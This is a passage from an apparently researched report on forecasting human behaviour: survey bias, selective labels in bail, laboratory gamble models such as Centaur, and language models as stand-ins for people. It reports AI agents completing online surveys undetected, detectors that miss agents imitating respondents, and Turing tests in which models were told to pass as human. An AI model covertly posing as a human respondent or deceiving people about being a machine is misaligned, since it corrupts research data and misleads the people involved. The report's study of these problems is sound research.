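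The vaccination surveys did not meet this condition. The Census Bureau weighted Household Pulse by age, sex, race, education and state, but in late May its estimate was still more than ten points too high. The weighting would have removed nearly all of this error if vaccinated and unvaccinated people who matched on those traits had been equally likely to answer, and had answered truthfully. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and living in a rural area contributed, since both are related to vaccination and neither survey corrected for them. The Indian estimate that was 37 points too high had also been weighted.

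Pollsters can weight a survey to match a known total. Since June 2021 one American panel, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, has weighted its Covid surveys to the official vaccination count, so its error on that question is zero by design. The weighting helps with other questions to the extent that the same people are missing for the same reasons. A forecaster cannot use this method without an official count of something related to the behaviour being predicted.

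Changes in who responds can also look like changes in behaviour. Polls in 2012 showed large swings between the candidates, especially around the first televised debate. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than how people intended to vote, so the raw polls overstated how much voters changed their minds. Some of the apparent instability in human behaviour may likewise come from changes in who is recorded, and a panel that follows the same people can show how much.

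### A narrow range of societies

Reweighting records cannot add people who were never recorded. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) that most of psychology has this problem. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. They called such people WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

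They also reviewed experiments that included other societies, and WEIRD subjects were often at one extreme. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari were hardly fooled. If even the perception of a line varies this much, nobody can assume that fairness or trust is the same everywhere. The small differences between sites in *Many Labs 2* do not justify that assumption, because most of the samples were culturally close to the United States.

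Language models learn from a much larger record, but their answers are skewed in a similar direction. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared the answers of five models with those of people in many countries and found that the models were generally closer to people in WEIRD countries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched WEIRD values most closely, and the open-weight model BLOOM matched them least. All three models are now old. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation of five GPT models, whose answers most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

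*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) used a different test and got a slightly different result. It asked models to answer as a "typical person" and placed the answers on a map that sorts countries by their values. The answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe and were much less varied than human answers. Even if their average were right, a forecaster who relied on them would underestimate how many people hold unusual views.

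Models contain some information about other societies that their default answers do not show. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the language of a question can move a model's answers considerably towards the opinions of a particular country. Telling a model which country or group to represent is only partly effective, according to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation*.

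The importance of the narrow range of people in the records depends on the target population. The absence of foragers hardly affects a shop in Ohio that predicts its customers' purchases. The gap is serious when researchers present a finding about American students as a fact about people in general, or when a company uses a model built in one country in another.

### Outcomes known only for some people

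Some records include everyone but show the outcome only for people treated in a certain way. A court that wants to predict who will reoffend or fail to appear for trial can learn only from defendants whom judges released, because nobody knows what the others would have done. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the problem of selective labels, where the label is the outcome a system learns to predict. Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants. Arrest records have a related gap, because they depend on where police patrol.

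*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports that judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and that 15% of those failed to appear in court. Judges required money from the other 31%, many of whom stayed in jail because they could not pay. Suppose a court wants to know how many defendants would fail to appear if it released everyone without bail. Those who were released this way and failed to appear make up 0.69 × 15% ≈ 10% of all defendants. The total would be 10% if all the others came to court and 41% if none of them did, and the record alone does not narrow this range.

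An analyst can assume that detained defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with the same charge, age and criminal record. But judges see things in the courtroom that clerks don't record. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that predictions that ignore such information may be badly biased.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have files that look the same. Half have relatives in the courtroom who will make sure they return, and 10% of this half would miss their trial if released. The other half have no such relatives, and 40% of them would miss it. A judge who notices the relatives releases the first 500 and detains the rest. The record then contains 50 missed trials among 500 releases, so a system trained on it predicts a 10% risk for everyone with such a file. If a court trusted the system and released all 1,000, 25% would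 miss their trial.

Reweighting cannot correct this, because nothing in the file separates the two halves. Even with better files, the usual corrections assume that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is unreasonable when experts make the decisions, since no judge would release some defendants. It proposes using the experts' agreement as data, so that if judges consistently detain a certain kind of defendant, the system can learn that such defendants are a high risk even though no outcome exists. This works if the judges agree because they are right, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the system will learn that prejudice. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends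 on assumptions that nobody can verify from the record.

### Reasons that leave no trace

A record usually shows what someone did without showing why. A study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, shows how this can mislead. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 adults who had signed up to take online surveys, a group that includes people who click answers at random to collect the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested several ways of removing these random clickers. One was to ask respondents for their name and address and keep only those who appeared in a national list of voters.

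About half of the respondents refused to give their details. The people who refused were the more careful group, though a pollster might take refusal as a sign of fraud. Only 3% of those who refused answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of which asked about rare characteristics, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. Keeping only the people on the voter list therefore raised the share of these implausible answers from 7% to 12%. Mercer thinks many people refused simply to protect their privacy, or were not on the list because they had not registered to vote.

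Pew can predict how many people will refuse next time without knowing why they refuse, as long as the mix of reasons stays the same. But suppose it promises to delete every address after a week. People who care about privacy may now agree, while people with something to hide still refuse. The old refusal rate doesn't show how many people are in each group, so Pew cannot use it to predict how far the rate will fall. To the forecaster, the change will look like conditional shift, with the same kind of people suddenly behaving differently. Asking people for their reasons would help, though some would not give the true ones.

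### Answers written by AI

A record of human behaviour can also contain answers that no human composed. Estimates of how common this is in online surveys range from almost none to most of the sample, partly because researchers count different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer from people who hand a whole survey to an AI agent. They consider it much harder for agents to join survey panels and operate there without a human, and they see little evidence that this happens. One of the five authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it.

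The best evidence on how often online study participants get help from chatbots comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them by time to the workers' 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the submissions, and the share did not rise noticeably between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases. The 1.0% estimate may be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services, and the researchers could not see that use. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since the study included only regular ChatGPT users.

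In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy and recorded their keystrokes and pasted text. They judged that under 10% of participants on Prolific had used AI, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not tell whether someone had asked a chatbot to invent an answer, which would replace the person's opinion, or only to tidy one up.

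Fully automated respondents appear to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The lead author suspects that older scripts, not chatbots, produced the flagged answers, because those answers were poor and chatbots tested on the same survey did better than people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an AI agent could complete surveys undetected, objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders test its detection tool.

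Careless and dishonest humans are still a larger problem than AI in many surveys. In the Pew survey, 18% of respondents claimed to have done at least one thing that almost certainly nobody in the sample had done, such as visiting the International Space Station. Only 1% of the written answers looked like the work of AI, though Mercer acknowledges that subtler ones may have gone undetected. Dishonest respondents also often claimed to be young or Hispanic. If a pollster gives extra weight to those groups because too few of them answered, the false answers get extra weight too. Removing suspected fake respondents improved most measures of quality but slightly worsened the estimate of the 2024 vote. Fake respondents tended to say that they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, which had offset a bias towards Democrats.

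Detectors of AI-written survey answers work well only against simple uses of AI. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six detectors on human answers from before 2020 and AI answers to the same questions. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen AI response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing would score 0.50. The best detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.93 when a model wrote each answer from the question alone, but most scored between 0.50 and 0.65 when an agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey.

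The researchers did better by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. The agents wrote answers of similar length, seldom gave very short ones and filled in optional questions that people skip. A detector based on these patterns scored 0.75 on average. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of humans, it caught 28% of the agents. In a survey of 10,000 respondents, 100 of them agents, it would flag about 28 agents and 495 humans, so about 95% of those flagged would be human.

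Platforms also give workers little reason to stop using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were paid for 99.6% of the submissions in which ChatGPT had helped, including all 60 where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was recorded. About half of the cases involved ratings, multiple choice or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for written text does not check. At a rate of 1%, the damage to most averages will be small. In one simulation they cite, help with 10% of responses shrank an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations.

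Text on the open web has changed much more. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four pages a crawler could collect in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI, and that the share is growing faster each year. The estimate allows for the detector's mistakes, which would have exaggerated it. A model trained on recent web pages therefore learns partly from the output of earlier models. Its developers can avoid this by using only pages from before late 2022, but those pages contain nothing about how people have behaved since.

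## Predicting choices in experiments a model has not seen

Laboratory experiments avoid many of the gaps in everyday records, because researchers design the situation and record every response. In one common task, people choose between two gambles. TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024) gives the example of a choice between a certain €100 and a 75% chance of €150. Many people take the certain €100, although the gamble pays €112.50 on average.

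A few numbers fully describe a choice between gambles, so researchers can decide exactly how a new situation will differ from the old ones. They can change the amounts and the odds, recruit different people, or replace the gambles with another task. A model may pass one of these transfer tests and fail another.

### Gambles drawn at random

In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) describe competitions that test models on new gambles. The organisers define a large space of possible gambles, draw some at random and publish how people chose between them. Teams submit models, and the organisers score them on a second random draw. The new gambles differ in detail from the published ones, but both sets are drawn from the same space, so the published gambles are representative of the new ones by design.

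The first of these competitions took place in 2015. The best entries all built on a model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which simulates thousands of decision-makers. Each one compares the average payoffs of the two gambles, imagines a few possible outcomes of each, and makes some random errors. Some of the imagined outcomes are pessimistic, and others are drawn as if every payoff were equally likely.

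Erev and colleagues suggest that the BEAST model succeeds because people doubt the stated odds and use the description of a gamble to recall similar past experiences. Prospect theory, the best-known account of choices between gambles, instead assumes that people believe the stated odds and value each gamble separately. If Erev and colleagues are right, people, like learned systems, generalise from samples of their past, although Landgrebe and Smith deny that human intelligence rests on this.

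### The thirteen thousand gambles

The 2015 competition had only 150 gambles, too few to train a neural network well. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues argued that machine learning had struggled to predict human decisions mainly for lack of data. They collected choices13k, a dataset of more than 240,000 judgments by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on over 13,000 pairs of gambles.

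In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues used it to compare theories with neural networks. They began with networks that had to take the form of an existing theory, then removed the restrictions step by step. The least restricted network predicted choices better than the other networks and every human theory they tested. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* reports that the earlier theories left much of the variation unexplained even after the researchers had tuned them to the new data. The researchers explained the choices with a mixture of older theories that varied with features of each gamble, such as its largest and smallest payoffs.

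*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) then tested how well such networks, when trained on either choices13k or the 2015 data, predicted choices in the other. The 2015 data came from students in Israeli laboratories. The networks predict what share of people will choose each gamble. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error) on gambles held out from training.

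| Model | Source of training data | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Laboratory | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| BEAST | Laboratory | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Peterson's most flexible network | Online | 14.2 | 11.5 |

The laboratory network's error more than doubled on the online choices. Part of that increase came from noise in the online record, where only about 20 people faced each pair of gambles, compared with about 89 in the laboratory. With 20 people, chance alone can put the recorded share choosing a gamble off by about 11 percentage points. The two groups had also behaved differently. Noise cannot explain why the online network did worse on the laboratory choices, since the laboratory shares are more precise. Thomas and colleagues also concluded that the online network had not merely memorised its training data, because it had predicted held-out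 online gambles well.

The difference was greatest where one gamble was clearly better. Suppose gamble A pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 5% chance. Gamble B pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 10% chance. A offers at least as good a chance as B of winning any given sum or more, and a better chance for some sums. In pairs like this, between 84% and 100% of the laboratory students usually chose the better gamble. Among the online workers, the range was 62% to 97%.

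Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers simply chose more randomly. To test this, they adjusted the laboratory network's predictions. They assumed that 27.6% of the online workers guessed, and for the rest they multiplied the logarithm of the odds by 0.62, which moves the predictions towards 50%. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose A, the multiplication lowers this to 86%, and including the guessers lowers it further to 0.724 × 86% + 0.276 × 50% ≈ 76%.

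The correction, which uses only two numbers, reduced the laboratory network's error on the online choices from 16.6 to 12.4 points, most of the way to the 11.5 of the network trained on them. It also raised the error on the laboratory choices from 7.3 to 12.0, as expected if the extra randomness is specific to the online workers. Thomas and colleagues estimated both numbers from online choices, so a forecaster with only the laboratory record could not have made the correction.

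This was largely conditional shift, because people in the two places responded differently to the same kinds of gamble. The good fit does not prove that over a quarter of the online workers guessed, and the datasets also differed in pay and in how often people repeated each choice. The laboratory data are not necessarily the better record either. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which laboratory subjects often failed to follow instructions, and one comparison in which Mechanical Turk workers paid closer attention. For a company that wants to predict the choices of online workers, choices13k is the more representative dataset.

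### When a theory helps

A theory can extend a pattern to situations that the record does not contain. In an example from Andrews and colleagues, someone values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, can fit this answer by predicting $3 for every gamble. Expected utility theory can also fit it, by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

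The next gamble pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and the person values it at $11. The theory predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3. Before this gamble, the data gave no reason to prefer either model. The theory did better because it relates the value of one gamble to the value of another.

To see how often this happens with real data, Andrews and colleagues collected answers from 44 groups of people in 14 papers. They fitted each model to each group and tested it on every other group. Within a single group, the flexible methods had smaller errors than the economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but cumulative prospect theory's error was on average only 6% larger than that of the random forest, one of the flexible methods. Across groups, the random forest's worst errors were much larger than those of cumulative prospect theory.

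Andrews and colleagues also compared each transferred model with the same model refitted to the new group. Refitting helped the flexible methods far more than the theories, so a forecaster who can collect new data has less reason to prefer a theory. The gap between the two kinds of model narrowed when the researchers trained on three groups instead of one.

A theory helps less when the people themselves respond differently. For example, a theory of how students choose between gambles does not predict how many online workers will guess. The economic theories had almost no advantage in predicting one group's choices from another's when both had faced the same lotteries. The choices13k results fit this pattern, since BEAST's error also rose, from 9.9 to 15.9 points, when Thomas and colleagues applied it to the online workers.

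Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a second competition, in which teams could learn from 210 published problems and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. The winning team, whose members are among the paper's authors, gave a machine-learning method BEAST's predictions and features based on the ideas behind BEAST, so that the method could learn where the theory tends to go wrong.

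Plonsky and colleagues scored each model by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored about 24. A purely behavioural model came second with about 23, and the only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th of 20 with about 15. The differences between the best entries could be due to chance, but the entry without theory was clearly worse than the winner.

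*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning combination of behavioural theory and machine learning still predicted choices better than neural networks trained on large datasets. The combination also predicted choices in new experimental settings better than using people's choices from another setting as the prediction.

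Bourgin's group had similarly trained networks on BEAST's predictions before training them on any human choices. When Thomas and colleagues tried this with one of the networks trained on choices13k, its error on the laboratory choices fell from 13.9 to 11.7 points. Its error on the online choices also fell, from 11.4 to 10.0.

A flexible model can still predict choices better than existing theories when the record is broad enough. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network predicted them more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. The researchers then used the network to help improve the theory by building a model that people can interpret.

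### One model for many experiments

All these models need someone to reduce the task to a few numbers first. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, works from descriptions in ordinary language, so it can attempt almost any experiment that can be written down. It is Meta's language model Llama 3.1, trained further on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments.

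Each training example is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, the trials and that person's responses. Centaur predicts each response from everything before it in the transcript, including any earlier responses from the same person. It therefore predicts what an individual will choose, whereas the gambling models predict what share of a group will choose each option.

Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than Llama and better than specialised psychological models. Binz and colleagues then changed the tasks in three ways:

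- *The cover story.* Centaur had trained on a two-stage decision task in which people travel by spaceship. The new version used magic carpets but kept the same underlying structure.
- *The structure.* Centaur had learned from games in which people repeatedly choose between two options with uncertain rewards. The new game had three options.
- *The domain.* The new task consisted of logical reasoning problems, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

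Centaur predicted people's responses better than Llama in all three tests. It also did well on further tasks, including a long sequence of dependent decisions, where smaller models and models without the extra training were less consistent.

These tests show that some patterns learned in one experiment are useful in another, but not how different the second experiment can be. Adding a third option to a game is a modest change for a model trained on many similar games. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's training was so comprehensive that it is hard to judge how it would perform on something truly unexpected. Before the extra training, Llama had also been trained on a vast amount of text, which possibly included accounts of the experiments.

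In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of the two-stage task but no training on human choices in it. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur, with differences small enough to be due to chance. Centaur's extra training may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for this task. If a general model can do as well after reading about the task, Centaur's success is weak evidence that it has learned something special about human minds, though it is still evidence that people's choices in the task are predictable.

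Most of the critics' objections concern explanation. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining the mental processes that produce it, and so does not lead towards a theory of the mind. They note that Binz and colleagues called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in an early draft, but made a weaker claim in the published paper. Someone who only wants a forecast may not care about the mechanism.

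Orr and colleagues make one criticism that does matter for forecasting, which is that Centaur could learn patterns no human shows, such as better memory for long lists than for short ones. They cite tests of this kind by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. Theories of memory rule out such patterns. A model without such limits depends on its training data to exclude impossible behaviour, and the data may not do so in an unfamiliar task. The decision tree that valued every gamble at $3 failed for much the same reason.

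Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur and the people it predicts were not given the same task. Many participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly, while Centaur receives a written account of what happened. Nobody had tested whether people given the written versions would respond in the same way.

### From psychology to reading code

In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on nine earlier studies in which people read computer code and then predicted its output, looked for errors or rated how readable it was. Centaur's extra training had covered much simpler tasks. It predicted people's responses significantly better than Llama in seven studies. There was no clear difference in one, and Llama was slightly better in the other.

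Centaur's advantage over Llama was real but small, at 0.17 standard deviations. On average, Centaur gave the responses people made a probability of about 20%, compared with 16% for Llama. These are geometric averages, which fall sharply when a model gives a real response a probability near zero. In a study with only yes-or-no answers, the figures were 63% for Centaur and 54% for Llama, while guessing would have scored 50%. Lehmen and colleagues compared Centaur only with Llama, so a simpler model built for these tasks might have done as well or better.

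The task description, the code and the person's earlier answers were also removed, separately and together, to find the source of Centaur's advantage over Llama. Without the earlier answers, Centaur's lead grew to 0.43 standard deviations. Without the description or the code, it shrank to about 0.13. Centaur therefore seems to rely more on the task itself than Llama does, and less on repeating a person's habits.

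However, Centaur's lead increased sharply when all three were removed. Neither model then had any information about the task, so Centaur cannot have been predicting how people understand code. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that it had learned what answers in experiments usually look like, since many consist of a single character. Part of its lead over an untrained model in any new experiment may come from having learned this format.

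Llama made better use of the code than Centaur did in the three studies of short patterns known to confuse programmers. Lehmen and colleagues suggest these patterns may require kinds of thinking that are rare in Centaur's training data. If so, more varied training might help, but a forecaster would first have to find out what was missing.

### From the laboratory to everyday life

Models' success in predicting choices in new gambles and tasks is strong evidence against the claim that an unfamiliar situation makes behaviour unpredictable. But laboratory tests leave out much of what makes prediction difficult outside the laboratory. Researchers tell participants which options they have and usually state the odds. A borrower deciding whether to miss a payment has no list of options, and a lender may not know which ones the borrower is considering.

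The experiments also differ from everyday life in their stakes and timescale. Thomas and colleagues note that choices between two gambles for very small sums represent a tiny part of the risky decisions people make. A session is also too short to capture changes in participants' lives, such as a new job or a move to another city. If switching from students to online workers can double a model's error, switching from small bets to mortgages could well increase it more, though none of these experiments measured that effect.

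Andrews and colleagues worked out how much past transfer tests can guarantee about the next one. Take the error that a model exceeded in only 5% of its tests between the 44 groups. If a new group comes from the same source as the old ones, the model's error on it will stay within that limit with a probability of at least

0.95 × 43/45 ≈ 91%.

The guarantee weakens if the new group comes from a different source. Suppose that some kinds of group are up to Γ times more common, or Γ times less common, in the new source than in the old one. The analyst then has to recalculate the limit, giving more weight to tests on the kinds of group that are more common in the new source. An analyst who does not know the exact weights can use the highest limit that any weights in this range would produce. The model's error on the new group will stay within the recalculated limit with a probability of at least

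0.95 × 43/(44 + Γ²).

This is 85% when Γ is 2 and 59% when Γ is 5. If the new source contains kinds of group that could never have appeared among the old ones, no value of Γ is large enough and there is no guarantee. Families choosing mortgages could never have appeared among groups of volunteers pricing lotteries, so more lottery experiments would not provide a guarantee for them.

Andrews and colleagues suggest a way to extend their method to new policies, which also change the conditions under which people choose. An analyst would need many past cases in which someone fitted a model before a change and checked its forecasts afterwards. The same approach could work for predicting daily life from laboratory experiments. Each case would pair a model fitted to experiments with a record of what people later did outside them.

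## Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models learn from text about far more kinds of situation than any laboratory can stage, including mortgages, divorces and elections. Researchers therefore use them as stand-ins for people by describing a person and a situation and asking the model to respond as that person would. Depending on the purpose, the stand-in has to pass as human in conversation, show how a group would respond on average, or answer as one particular person would.

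### Passing as human in conversation

Landgrebe and Smith predicted that a chatbot trained on recorded conversations would fail in the next conversation or one soon after. One way to check this is a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator then says which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing.

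In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran five-minute games with 126 students and 158 Prolific workers. They told each language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. They also prompted some models to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine over the real person in 1,023 games.

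| Machine | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored low, which shows that interrogators could recognise a weak machine and were not simply guessing. The persona made a large difference. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

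Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 other Prolific workers and games fixed at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Llama had won 65% of its five-minute games against Prolific workers, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but a difference this small could be due to chance. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more to future work.

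The models replied believably in conversations nobody had held before, which refutes Landgrebe and Smith's prediction for typed conversations of up to 15 minutes. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective at exposing a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because training text contains so much writing about things like being in love. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did this, and those who did may just have been better at the game.

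In a Turing test, a perfect imitation of the human participants would win half of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73% because it matched interrogators' idea of a human better than real people did. It played an introverted young person, while the Prolific workers were 39 years old on average, and it still beat them in 76% of games. Its character shows little about how Prolific workers talk and nothing about what a particular worker would say next.

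Results also depend on the form of the conversation. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people correctly told a human group discussion from one written by a model 61% of the time. Machines were much less convincing in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took GPT-4o's spoken English for a human's in 26% of cases, compared with 87% for real speakers.

### Forecasting what an experiment will find

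In most tests of language models as stand-ins for groups, the models forecast effects, such as how much a cash payment raises vaccination, rather than rates of behaviour. Researchers focus on effects because they can compare these forecasts with the results of real experiments.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects in total. They forecast each treatment's effect by comparing the simulated answers with and without the treatment. These forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data.

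In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found something similar for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, and the combined forecasts of 119 experts at 0.87. Forecasts from the older GPT-3.5 correlated at only 0.07.

The Hewitt study has since appeared in *Nature* as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), with a slightly different set of effects. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended. It was lower for a second collection of 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments), where pooled expert forecasts did about as well as the model. The model's forecasts also exaggerated the effects. Steve Bickley, a researcher at the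 Queensland University of Technology, reports that the predicted effects were around twice their real size.

A model's forecasts can correlate highly with real effects and still exaggerate their size. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and a model forecasts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is perfect, so a campaigner could use the forecasts to pick the best message. But the forecasts are wrong by four points on average, the same average error as forecasting no effect for every message. Halving the forecasts would correct them if the model exaggerates every effect by the same factor.

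Bickley adds that the model did fairly well across demographic groups, though some differences in accuracy favoured white and Republican samples. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone, so the model and people must make partly different mistakes.

Language models are worse at reproducing interactions, in which a treatment's effect depends on the conditions. For example, a warning sign might change what pedestrians do by day but not at night. Forecasters need to know about such differences to apply a finding to a new setting. *The AI interviewer* summarises an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes another test, in which GPT-4 chose the correct outcome for about 78% of published field experiments but did worse on those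 about gender or outside the West. One likely reason is that some societies are scarce in the training text.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of people discussing foreign-policy problems, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. One experiment tested whether describing an epidemic in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved makes people take more risks. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six group comparisons. That alone is weak evidence, because guessing each direction by coin toss would get at least five right about 11% of the time. The simulation also matched the human results in all three experiments on individuals. Zhu, Hu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

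### Results that the model may have seen

A model that reproduces a published finding may have learned it from the paper. This is called leakage, and it makes a test that partly measures memory look like a test of transfer.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found signs of leakage when they tested simulated people for the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The simulated people showed a strong effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one.

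A model's estimates can also suggest leakage. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) used models to simulate a Swedish trial that paid people 200 kronor to get a Covid vaccination. GPT-4o estimated the effect at 4.2 percentage points, which matched the published estimate for the whole trial but not the 4.7 points among the 60% of participants whom the researchers had set aside for testing. However, the match could be a coincidence, and a model that has seen a result may not reproduce it. The public training data of another model, OLMo 2, includes the Swedish trial, but that model got the results wrong.

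The best protection is to use results that appeared after training ended. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) collected 36 papers, nearly all on randomised trials, whose findings first became public in 2026. She gave the models, which had no internet access, the researchers' preregistered plans and asked for a numerical forecast of each effect. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, she asked for the effect directly instead of having the model play the participants.

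GPT-6 Astra, the newest model she tested, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released after its training data ended. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a typical error of 0.082, or about 4.1 points. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

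The models did not make the doubling error either. The slope of the line relating Astra's forecasts to the results was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the sizes agreed on average. The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate. Each model gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, it did so between 75% and 83% of the time.

Some results could still have leaked through a talk or an early draft. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and asked the models to report any result they remembered. The models reported none for these papers, though they recognised results from some papers she had already excluded. She also dropped the papers each model had forecast best, where leakage would be most likely. Even with up to half of the papers removed, the models remained more accurate than the average from the other papers.

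This is strong evidence that models can forecast effects they have not seen. But trials usually end well before their results appear, so most of the behaviour probably took place while the model's training data were still being collected. The test is therefore better evidence that the model had not memorised the results than that its forecasts stay accurate when people change. Vivalt also could only use trials that had detailed plans and results matching those plans, and such trials may be easier to forecast than others.

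### Realistic answers and wrong effects

When no experiment exists, researchers often check a simulation by comparing its answers with real survey answers. If the answers look realistic, they trust the effects too. But a simulation with realistic answers can still get the effect wrong. Suppose people score 54 out of 100 on support for a policy without a message and 55 with it, so the effect is one point. A simulation that gives 50 and 60 is wrong by four and five points, and puts the effect at ten. Another that gives 59 and 60 is wrong by five points both times, but gets the effect exactly right.

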